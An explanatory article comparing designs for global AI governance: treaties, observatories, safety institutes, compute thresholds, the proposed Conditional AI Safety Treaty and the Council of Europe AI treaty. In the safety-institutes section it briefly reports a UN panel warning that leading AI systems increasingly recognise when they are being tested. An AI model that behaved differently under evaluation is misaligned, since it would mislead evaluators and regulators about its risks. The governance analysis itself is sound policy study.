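# Combining a treaty, an observatory, safety institutes and regional rules in global AI governance

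## What a layered architecture is and what each part does

Global AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. A layered, or hybrid, architecture is one way to organize it, in which several institutions share the work and each has its own task and members. The usual parts are a treaty, an observatory that collects evidence, a network of government institutes that test AI models, a publicly funded research consortium, and regional rules.

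Such designs respond to a geographical problem. A company in one country builds a model that runs on chips from suppliers in several others, and people use it nearly everywhere. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region, puts the United States' share of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Over a billion people use conversational AI each week. Yet most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

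Binding law has a narrower reach than AI technology. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) describes international responses as overwhelmingly nonbinding. Most binding regulation comes from individual states or from the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 is the main example. A government can pass a law on how its own hospitals use a model trained abroad, but it has no inspectors where the model was trained.

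Layered designs use a combination of smaller institutions and rules to do some of the work that a single world agency could do. Such an agency might be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but Chesterman found no interest in an ambitious new structure, and no money for one, when UN members discussed AI at their 2024 summit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a recent version of the layered design, in which global rules form the base, regional norms support them and industry standards cover what remains. It includes both binding treaties and voluntary codes.

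### The five parts

The treaty sets obligations under international law for the governments that join it. These governments usually meet at intervals, in a Conference of the Parties, to review how members apply the text and perhaps develop it. But a treaty binds states, and private firms make many of the most important decisions. According to Chesterman, these include what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A treaty also cannot establish whether a particular model is dangerous, so someone has to examine the model itself.

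An observatory collects and publishes evidence on AI systems, incidents and policies, but makes no rules. Geoff Mulgan and colleagues proposed one in 2023, with a standardized incident database, a registry of important systems and an annual report. The UN scientific panel similarly assesses research for governments, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. Evidence bodies depend on data that companies may not release. They also face what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it only after the time to decide has passed.

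The safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research how to test them. Several governments launched institutes around the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. As a network, they can jointly test the same models to compare and improve their methods. A bad result has no binding effect unless a law or agreement gives it one, and institutes often need a company's consent to access its models. Chesterman notes that US government scrutiny of frontier models before release was voluntary in 2026, with a classified benchmarking process. The UN panel also warns that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

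A public research consortium pools money, computers and staff to produce knowledge that anyone can use. The usual comparison is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Lewis Ho and colleagues have proposed an "AI Safety Project" with large computing resources and access to companies' own models. Models might leak through that access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems. Even an excellent consortium cannot make developers adopt its findings.

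Regional rules apply and enforce shared principles. When the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through its AI Act (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The AI Act provides the regulator to enforce the duty the treaty sets. Regional bodies can also adapt shared aims to local needs. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) finds this practice in forums representing 62% of the world's economy. But some regional rules are not binding, and even a strict regional law governs only one market. It reaches further only where companies find it easier to follow the strictest rules everywhere, which is known as the Brussels Effect.

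The parts of this architecture have different members. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI governance instruments from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal membership). The UN's panel and its companion dialogue among governments scored 1, the Council of Europe treaty 0.40, the EU AI Act 0.33 and the network of safety institutes 0.25. The scores are the researchers' own readings of public documents, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps between scores. A country may therefore take part in UN discussions of AI risk without belonging to the network of institutes that test the models.

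### Treaty terms, with an example of each

If a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed it is not yet bound by it, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. The United States has been in this position since it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024.

A state or the EU binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, often after its parliament approves. The EU ratified the AI treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A treaty enters into force when it takes legal effect for those that have consented to it. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, this treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database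 listed 21 signatories and one ratification, so the treaty was not in force.

A framework convention establishes general obligations and a decision-making body, and leaves detail to later protocols, annexes or national law. A protocol is a further treaty with specific duties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a framework convention, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on the substances that deplete ozone, is a protocol to it. This structure is attractive for AI because it is flexible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that negotiators can make duties more or less specific depending on how much political will and technical certainty there is. But a convention could be so broad that it requires very little, so the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend naming the likely protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them.

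Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that states or companies accept without being legally bound, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Soft law can become binding over time. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not originally binding, but according to the United Nations guide, its provisions reflected customary law or later became part of it.

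A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. The internet has one, with separate venues for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare, and so does AI. Johannes Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred AI institutions in 2025. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, the study found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labor. A layered architecture could be described as a regime complex with a deliberate division of labor.

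### The models designers choose from

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most proposals for AI institutions borrow from older institutions, and several borrow from more than one. The review by Maas and Villalobos, *International AI Institutions*, is the most complete survey of the options. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models.

| Model | Function | Common example | An objection |
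|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared facts for governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Scientists agree less about AI risks, and companies restrict data |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on a response, often through soft law | G7, G20 | A broad membership may agree only on the minimum |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and may certify compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may fall behind the technology |
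| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous activity through bans, licenses or inspection | IAEA | States may refuse such close oversight |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Warns of incidents and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | The reaction may come too late |
| International joint research | Pools resources for a common scientific goal | CERN | Models may leak, and companies may lose safety staff |
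| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to those without it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Dangerous capabilities may spread too |

The five parts of a layered architecture do not match these rows one to one. An observatory belongs in the first row and a research consortium in the sixth, while a treaty is a legal instrument that could support nearly any of them. Testing has no row of its own. The review mostly classifies proposed audits and inspections as enforcement, but today's safety institutes test without enforcing anything. Regional law appears mainly as an alternative approach, in which one jurisdiction regulates its own market and relies on those rules having effects elsewhere.

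Maas and Villalobos also sketch hybrids, such as an "integrated regulator" that would both coordinate rules and verify compliance. These hybrids combine several functions in one institution, whereas a layered architecture spreads them over several institutions and has to connect them. Some designers would do this through a central treaty. Others prefer a looser network. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, from Brookings, takes the second view and calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. The map is of limited use as a guide to action because most of the proposals are vague about the specific attributes an institution would need. Maas and Villalobos add that states now often prefer to extend existing norms and bodies rather than found new ones.

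### One body or many

The dispute over whether to concentrate governance at all is older. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to address it. The paper defines centralization as putting an issue under the authority of one umbrella body, and fragmentation as leaving it to a patchwork of organizations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. It compares the two on six criteria, though most real systems fall somewhere between them.

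One argument for centralization is that it can give an institution more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is strong enough that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such an authority, treaties can conflict with each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and its parties did not resolve the conflict until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A single body is also more efficient because it avoids duplicate secretariats, meetings and reports, whose cost falls hardest on poorer states and civil society groups.

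But centralised agreements are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Central bodies can also be brittle once they exist, because they adapt badly or give lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues concede, however, that powerful actors can also dominate a fragmented system by sending people to every meeting. The fourth criterion is the trade-off between breadth and depth. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, which lowered the demands on all parties.

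The remaining two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, can each count for or against a central body. Forum shopping means choosing whichever venue suits one's interests. Rich states used it to move intellectual property out of the UN's trade and development body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used it to leave a slow forum and obtain the Ottawa Treaty. A central body can coordinate policy by design, but separate agreements sometimes become aligned without one. The WTO, for example, grew over several decades out of a general tariff agreement and numerous smaller trade treaties.

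Cihon and colleagues reach no general verdict because the outcome depends heavily on how the central body is designed. A good design could make the body worth having, but a bad one might lock in its faults and prove "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also suspect that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. States with a technological lead have opposed limits on autonomous weapons, and a new organization would not remove their reasons for doing so. They advise monitoring the existing institutions to see whether they conflict, coordinate or fill gaps without being prompted.

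The evidence is a set of chosen episodes, with no count of successes and failures, and the world trade system is used as an example of central power, slow bargaining and self-organization. The criteria therefore cannot settle the dispute, but they make a good checklist, which has to be applied to each part of a layered architecture separately. The treaty may be slow while the testing network is quick, and a government or company looking for a lenient forum needs only one weak part.

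### Two questions for every case

Safety institutes can keep up with changes in AI more easily than treaties can, because an institute can revise a test without asking anyone abroad, while amending a treaty takes the consent of all its parties unless the treaty provides otherwise. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower end of that range, the length would double thirteen times in the time it took to negotiate the Uruguay Round of trade agreements.

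To hold an institution or company to account, somebody has to be able to see what it does, demand reasons for it and impose a consequence. In a layered architecture, different bodies may hold these powers. States answer to one another under a treaty, a safety institute answers to its own government, and a company answers to a regulator only in markets that have one. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports the panel's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no active part in the major discussions of AI governance.

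## Proposed designs: a treaty at the centre or a network of bodies

Most proposals for global AI governance use the same parts but differ on which should come first. Some are built around a treaty, others rely on a network of bodies, and a few begin with loose cooperation and add binding duties later.

### A framework convention with some firm rules

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, compares two ways of writing treaties on AI. In the piecemeal approach, states negotiate a detailed treaty on one issue, such as autonomous weapons, and make no provision for later agreements. A framework convention covers far more issues in less detail, but its broad duties, however vague, bind members as soon as it enters into force.

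Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid, in which states write detailed obligations now where they already agree and leave disputed matters to protocols. The drafters of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulated the transport of waste in detail but left liability for a later protocol. In an AI convention, the general provisions could cover scientific assessment, safety standards, joint research, emergency response and benefit sharing, and the detailed ones would include outright prohibitions.

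It is less clear how much states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, both supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They also see growing support for banning some systems. Their suggested candidates are systems that can plan over long periods, may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or are easy to misuse. But endorsing trustworthy AI is a much weaker commitment than banning a class of systems. AI agents already plan and carry out long software tasks, so a ban on long-range planning would now cover commercial products.

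Work on narrower prohibitions continues. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from safety institutes and frontier AI companies, discussed which risks nobody should be allowed to take and how to enforce such limits. The participants were not negotiating for their governments, so the session is better evidence of interest in such limits than of agreement between states.

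The argument for a wide scope is partly geopolitical. Villalobos and Maas think current trends could produce two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their technical lead. China might then lead a second group of countries that felt excluded, with more emphasis on sharing benefits. A single convention could include general duties on both safety and benefit sharing and leave the details to protocols. This would also give governments time to learn. Treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades.

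The main drawback of starting with a framework convention is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force 10 and 21 years after that convention. The ozone regime was much faster, with the Montreal Protocol entering into force only four months after the Vienna Convention. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück suggests that most protocols are slow because the deadlock over details that usually leads states to choose a framework convention is still there when they start on the protocol.

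To address this problem, Villalobos and Maas propose a timetable for protocols and an international institution that can verify compliance from the start. If states would not accept such an institution, the convention could set up a basic verification system that the Conference of the Parties could develop without a new protocol. Members could also make access to their markets depend on meeting common standards for managing risk. These economic incentives would probably be more effective than the deadlines, since governments can hold talks on time without reaching an agreement.

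The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas propose a different one, which would be open to all states and cover advanced models in more detail.

### Tolerable and unacceptable risk

A more specific version comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. It lists nine possible protocols and suggests starting with one on public safety and security.

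That protocol would sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop or run systems above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. A council would take the main political decisions with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in all the others.

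They also give a reason to agree early on how to share the benefits. Companies and governments are more likely to accept and honour a promise to redistribute wealth if they make it before the wealth exists. One example is the proposed Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would commit in advance to donate all its profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

The tiers set out what should follow from each level of risk, but not how to measure the level. What counts as tolerable is partly a question of values, which is a good reason to give a political council the final say. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU declared that they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks, so the idea of thresholds has some official support. The harder problem is timing, because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has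 trained it, or even released it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A rule about who may train a model therefore has to rely on something regulators can measure beforehand.

### Where to set the compute threshold

Most treaty proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The chips used for training are also physical objects made by a concentrated industry. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

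Proposed compute thresholds vary by a factor of 10,000. The table draws on the review of proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which reports a specific procedure for revising the threshold in only one of the first four proposals. The comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, uses Belfield's estimate that its training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Proposal | Regulation starts at | Share of GPT-4's compute | Stricter limits or other measures | How the threshold would change |
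|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 1/20,000 | In a related proposal, only an international consortium may go above 10²⁴ | Member states review it at least once a year in Geneva |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 1/200 | Only a joint laboratory may go above 10²³; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No procedure reported |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/20 | Firms need a licence to train larger models | No procedure reported |
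| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1/2 | Also considers model size and expected capabilities | No procedure reported |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No figure | – | Institutes may add other measures | Safety institutes set and revise it |

The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model trained with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's ban would start at 1.25 times the compute of GPT-4. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030, which is 20,000 times the PauseAI threshold. Any of these thresholds would therefore easily cover the largest developers, and the choice between them mostly affects how many smaller developers would also be covered.

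National and regional lawmakers have chosen higher figures and quicker ways to change them. The EU's legal threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and a vetoed California bill both used 10²⁶. All three texts allowed an office or official to update the figure without a new law. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think reviews may be necessary as often as every couple of months, which would be hard to combine with an annual meeting of states.

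There is also disagreement about whether the compute threshold should fall or rise over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a threshold meant to catch that capability has to fall. If the compute required halves every *h* months, a threshold that starts at *C* should be *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. If it halved every year, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP within three years. But Belfield says the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold should rise over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

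A falling threshold tracks a fixed level of danger, but gradually covers universities and small companies too. A rising threshold keeps the burden on a few large firms, but capabilities that once required government scrutiny become available without it. Whoever revises the threshold has to choose between the two, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

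Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten published their own treaty design in March 2025, as the final part of *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty is conditional because it would let developers build models above the compute threshold unless an audit found an unacceptable risk. Ideally, it would cover civilian and military models from both companies and governments, and they think it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

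The safety institutes would have the central role. They would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. Institutes or other public bodies would also test each model above the threshold during training, which would require more access than an ordinary user has. With the fullest access, an evaluator can inspect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and retrain the model to see what it might do if others controlled it. Institutes could also require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below an agreed level.

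Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, such as its protection against model theft. They would also check its governance, including risk management and safety culture, meaning whether staff and managers really give safety priority. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Governments would verify compliance by tracking chip sales, monitoring data centres and their energy use, and inspecting sites. An international body might carry out the inspections so that states would not have to trust their rivals' inspectors.

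Unlike the design by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, this one makes no exception for an international research laboratory, which would face the same audits as a private company. This avoids the assumption that a project is safe because several governments own it, but it also means that the treaty offers no protected place to study systems too dangerous for ordinary development.

### One model under the conditional treaty

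A hypothetical case shows how the provisions would work together. Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in a member state plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, and another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for later training to improve the model's abilities. The company rents the chips from a cloud provider.

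The institutes first have to decide whether the treaty covers the model. Its total training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold, but pretraining alone is under it. Researchers disagree about which figure to use. If the institutes count both stages, the authorities can check the company's figures against the cloud provider's reports without having to judge what the model can do. This check is weakest when a company divides the work between providers in different countries, because somebody would have to add up the providers' reports.

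A private auditor then examines the company, a step that draws on long experience in other fields. For example, nuclear plants in the United States undergo cybersecurity inspections, and the IAEA assesses safety culture by reading a plant's procedures and interviewing its staff. A good result would show that the company is careful, but it could still build a dangerous model.

The first decision that depends on immature tests comes during training, when the national institute has to decide whether the company may continue. Suppose the half-trained model does well on a difficult set of biology questions. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a good score does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous, since answering questions falls well short of helping a novice make a weapon, whereas a poor score means the model is probably safe as far as that risk goes. Even a poor score is reassuring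 only if the testers got the model's best performance, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result substantially.

The institute could look for stronger evidence, such as Righetti's hypothetical randomized controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. The result might persuade ministers and the public, but a trial takes time, and the institute would have to decide whether training should stop in the meantime. The trial would also cover only one danger, and evaluators cannot list in advance every way a model might cause harm.

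The company now submits its safety case, and the institute must make a second decision, for which the tests are inadequate. This part of the treaty is modelled on practice in other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. But AI evaluators have no accepted way to turn test scores into a yearly probability that people will lose control of a model. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

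The proposed treaty's wording leaves unclear who has the burden of proof. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while governments should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that it does. With today's tests, an institute may often be unable to reach either conclusion. The project would then stop if the developer had to prove safety, but continue if the institute had to prove danger. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show positive evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk sectors. The treaty's drafters would need to settle the question in the text.

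The proposal's summary gives the institutes authority to pause development if they find an unacceptable risk, but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to governments. If the company's home government refused to enforce a pause, perhaps because it valued the model for defence, other members could monitor the data centre's energy use or request a short-notice inspection. They might prove that training had continued, but the provisions include no penalty. Foreign governments would also have to trust the institute's original finding, because an institute may be able to run its deepest tests only on models from its own country.

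Ending the pause is the third decision that relies on the tests. The company would presumably change the model and ask for another evaluation. A better score could mean either that the danger was gone or that the test had missed it.

### The case for a network

The conditional treaty gives demanding work to institutions that are still developing their methods. A February 2025 Brookings commentary by Cameron Kerry and three colleagues instead proposes keeping many separate bodies and improving the connections between them. It compares AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one link fails. Other forums can continue the work when one stalls. Governments can also see which methods succeed when several forums try different ones.

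The main example is the G7, a group of rich democracies that has twice acted first on AI, with larger organizations then spreading the result. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has a wider membership, took up the work and adopted AI principles in 2019. The G20, which includes China, then based a declaration on them. After the release of ChatGPT, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers in late 2023. Dozens of other governments joined a group to support the code, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report on how they apply it.

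This is good evidence that networks can move quickly. It is weaker evidence that they can replace a treaty, because the results were principles, declarations and voluntary codes, which governments in any forum find easier to agree on than binding law.

The argument from resilience also depends on whether another member of the network can do the job of one that fails. Several organizations can publish ethical principles, so losing one does little damage. But if only one institute has deep access to a company's models, no other can take over when a government closes it or the company withdraws its consent.

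Brookings also relies on Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its members. The work of coordination grows in a similar way, since ten organizations form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190. Large governments can send staff to follow most of these relationships, but small ones cannot. Kerry and colleagues accept that the network needs wider participation, especially from poorer countries. They also warn that the internet's open design helped harmful information spread and left security problems for engineers to fix later. Brookings receives donations from Meta and Microsoft, which both develop AI, but states that donations do not influence its findings.

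Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reach a similar position on political grounds. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their 2024 proposal would have countries join different institutions for different purposes, an arrangement Klein and Patrick call "multi-multilateral". They doubt that a comprehensive agreement is feasible soon, because countries compete over AI, because China, the EU and the United States regulate it differently, and because treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify. They expect nonbinding agreements and shared norms to come first, and think these might later lead to binding agreements. Huw Roberts and colleagues add that an expert body could guide such a system informally by identifying common goals and helping institutions form partnerships.

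Both groups of researchers use climate policy as their precedent. It has treaties, including a framework convention, alongside scientific assessments, UN agencies, small clubs of countries and business coalitions. The example therefore supports combining a treaty with a network at least as well as it supports a network alone.

### What each side says to the other

The most serious objection to a treaty is that it would arrive late and contain little. Countries that cannot agree on firm rules today may sign vague ones, and some governments will then do only the minimum. Villalobos and Maas accept this danger, but reply that vague duties set a minimum standard and leave ambitious governments free to do more, while members can negotiate the rest through the treaty's institutions. They add that a weak agreement is arguably better than none.

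That reply is convincing only if members keep negotiating. A weak treaty can also do harm if governments cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The hybrid design reduces this danger because it includes some firm duties from the start, but it requires countries to agree early on the kind of rules they find difficult.

The main objection to a network is that it cannot force developers or governments to comply. A developer can ignore a voluntary code, and a government can leave one forum for a more lenient one. Brookings acknowledges that differences between national rules could enable a race to the bottom. It proposes making these rules compatible through technical standards and having safety institutes recognize each other's work. It also expects close allies to cooperate more deeply than the UN could, because tension between the United States and China limits what a universal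 body can agree on.

This answer works well where companies benefit from common rules, such as standards that let them sell one product in many countries. It works less well for a pause in development, because a company that stops may lose its lead to one that does not. The treaty's supporters have the better argument here, provided that the countries with frontier developers join. If the United States or China stayed out, a treaty would have much the same weakness as the network.

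### Designs that start loose and tighten

Some recent proposals try to avoid the choice by putting the steps in order. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN's annual discussion of AI to produce a single framework instrument, the Global AI Governance Roadmap, with six annexes. These would contain:

1. a common framework for evaluating frontier models;
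2. a declaration on AI and the integrity of information;
3. a plan to widen access to computing, data and skills, with a voluntary fund;
4. guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
5. a mechanism to help different regulatory systems accept each other's documents and checks;
6. a paper on how to coordinate the institutions, with a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory among the options.

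The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend the first six agreeing on the outline and the next twelve gathering evidence, partly from the UN scientific panel. In the last six they would negotiate a text and submit it to the General Assembly. This is more practical than writing everything into one treaty, because experts could prepare the technical annexes while diplomats argued about the political ones. It could also give poorer countries a reason to take part, since the package would cover access to computing as well as safety.

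Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN designed the Global Dialogue for discussion, not negotiation, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. Governments would therefore need to change its mandate or negotiate the text elsewhere. The proposal calls for "enforceable" expectations of online platforms, but the General Assembly's approval alone would not make the text binding. Camelli and de Mooij also expect resistance from countries invested in other processes, such as the G7's. They point to international tax, where a UN convention and an older OECD-led process have raised worries about duplication.

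The China-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a larger role for the UN. The General Assembly would mandate a new platform to coordinate UN bodies, set standards and exercise some oversight. International conventions would then gradually add duties for member states. This reverses the usual order of a framework convention, in which the treaty comes first and creates the institutions. Governments could start without waiting for ratification, but the platform would have to establish its authority before it had much legal power.

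On the platform, technical experts would handle routine problems, specialist organizations would handle those of a particular sector, and national leaders would handle the most serious. The World Internet Conference also suggests classifying AI risks on an international scale, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, and creating binding procedures for disputes between governments, companies and the public. The proposal gives the platform "necessary" oversight powers but does not specify who could order a developer to stop.

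Belfield starts from the safety institutes instead. They would test frontier models together, and the AI summits would turn their experience into common safeguards. An international agency would later grow out of this cooperation, check whether countries applied the safeguards, and try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would put pressure on countries by barring those without a regulatory system certified by the agency from importing the most advanced AI chips.

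Of the designs that begin with a network, this one has the clearest means of enforcement. It relies on frontier developers continuing to need huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it. Politics may be a bigger difficulty, because the agreement would build on existing export controls. China would have to accept a common regime based on a measure that the United States has used against it. The World Internet Conference lists such controls among the causes of distrust and fragmentation in AI governance.

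## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

None of the treaties in these proposals exists. Governments have so far finished one binding international treaty on AI, through the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

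In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a group to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. Eleven non-member countries joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Mexico.

The Council of Europe's mandate shaped the treaty. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention requires parties to apply the human rights they already recognize to everything people do with AI, from designing a system to retiring it. It creates no new rights and does not regulate AI technology as such.

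### What members have to do

The treaty's seven principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The duties are weakest for the two principles closest to AI safety, reliability and safe innovation. Members must have measures "to ensure" accountability and privacy, but they need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability. For safe innovation, the treaty only calls on them to enable supervised environments for testing.

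Most of the treaty's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can rely on laws it already has. It can also use guidance and other nonbinding measures. A country with good laws on data protection and against discrimination might be able to join without passing an AI law.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a city uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing benefit and rejects a claim. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the national government must ensure that somebody has documented how it works and how the city uses it. Each government decides which effects on human rights are "significant". The claimant must get enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. The explanatory report adds that safeguards in such cases should include human review, before or after the decision. If the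 claimant had used a chatbot on the city's website, the city would probably have to disclose that it was a machine.

Article 16, on risk management, requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect how severe and how likely the harm is, include monitoring and written records, and continue throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, governments must also require testing before a system's first use and again after any significant change.

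Members must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty lists no such uses and leaves the decision to each government. One member could ban live facial recognition in public places while its neighbour allowed it, and both could comply with Article 16.

### Supervision and amendment

Each member must choose at least one domestic body to oversee compliance. The body has to be independent and impartial, with enough powers, expertise and resources to do the job. It can be an existing authority, such as a data protection regulator, and it can be part of a government department if it is separate enough from the people it supervises.

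International supervision is much lighter. A member reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. It has no fixed schedule, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary or when a majority of members or the Committee of Ministers asks. The treaty provides for no inspections or penalties, and individuals cannot complain to the Conference about a government. If one member thinks another has broken the treaty, the two must negotiate or agree on another peaceful way to settle the dispute.

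Any member, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee must then approve it, and it takes effect 30 days after every member has accepted it, so a single government can block a change. The drafters intended this procedure for minor technical changes and expected larger ones to come through protocols. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, but the treaty neither names any nor sets a date for negotiating them, as Villalobos and Maas recommend for framework conventions.

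### Defence, national security and research

Three exemptions limit the treaty's scope. One excludes national defence entirely, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organization's work.

The national security exemption is optional and less clear-cut. A member does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The same face-matching software could therefore be covered when detectives use it to find a burglar but exempt when an intelligence service uses it to find a foreign agent. The treaty has no international procedure for checking whether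 a government applies the exemption honestly.

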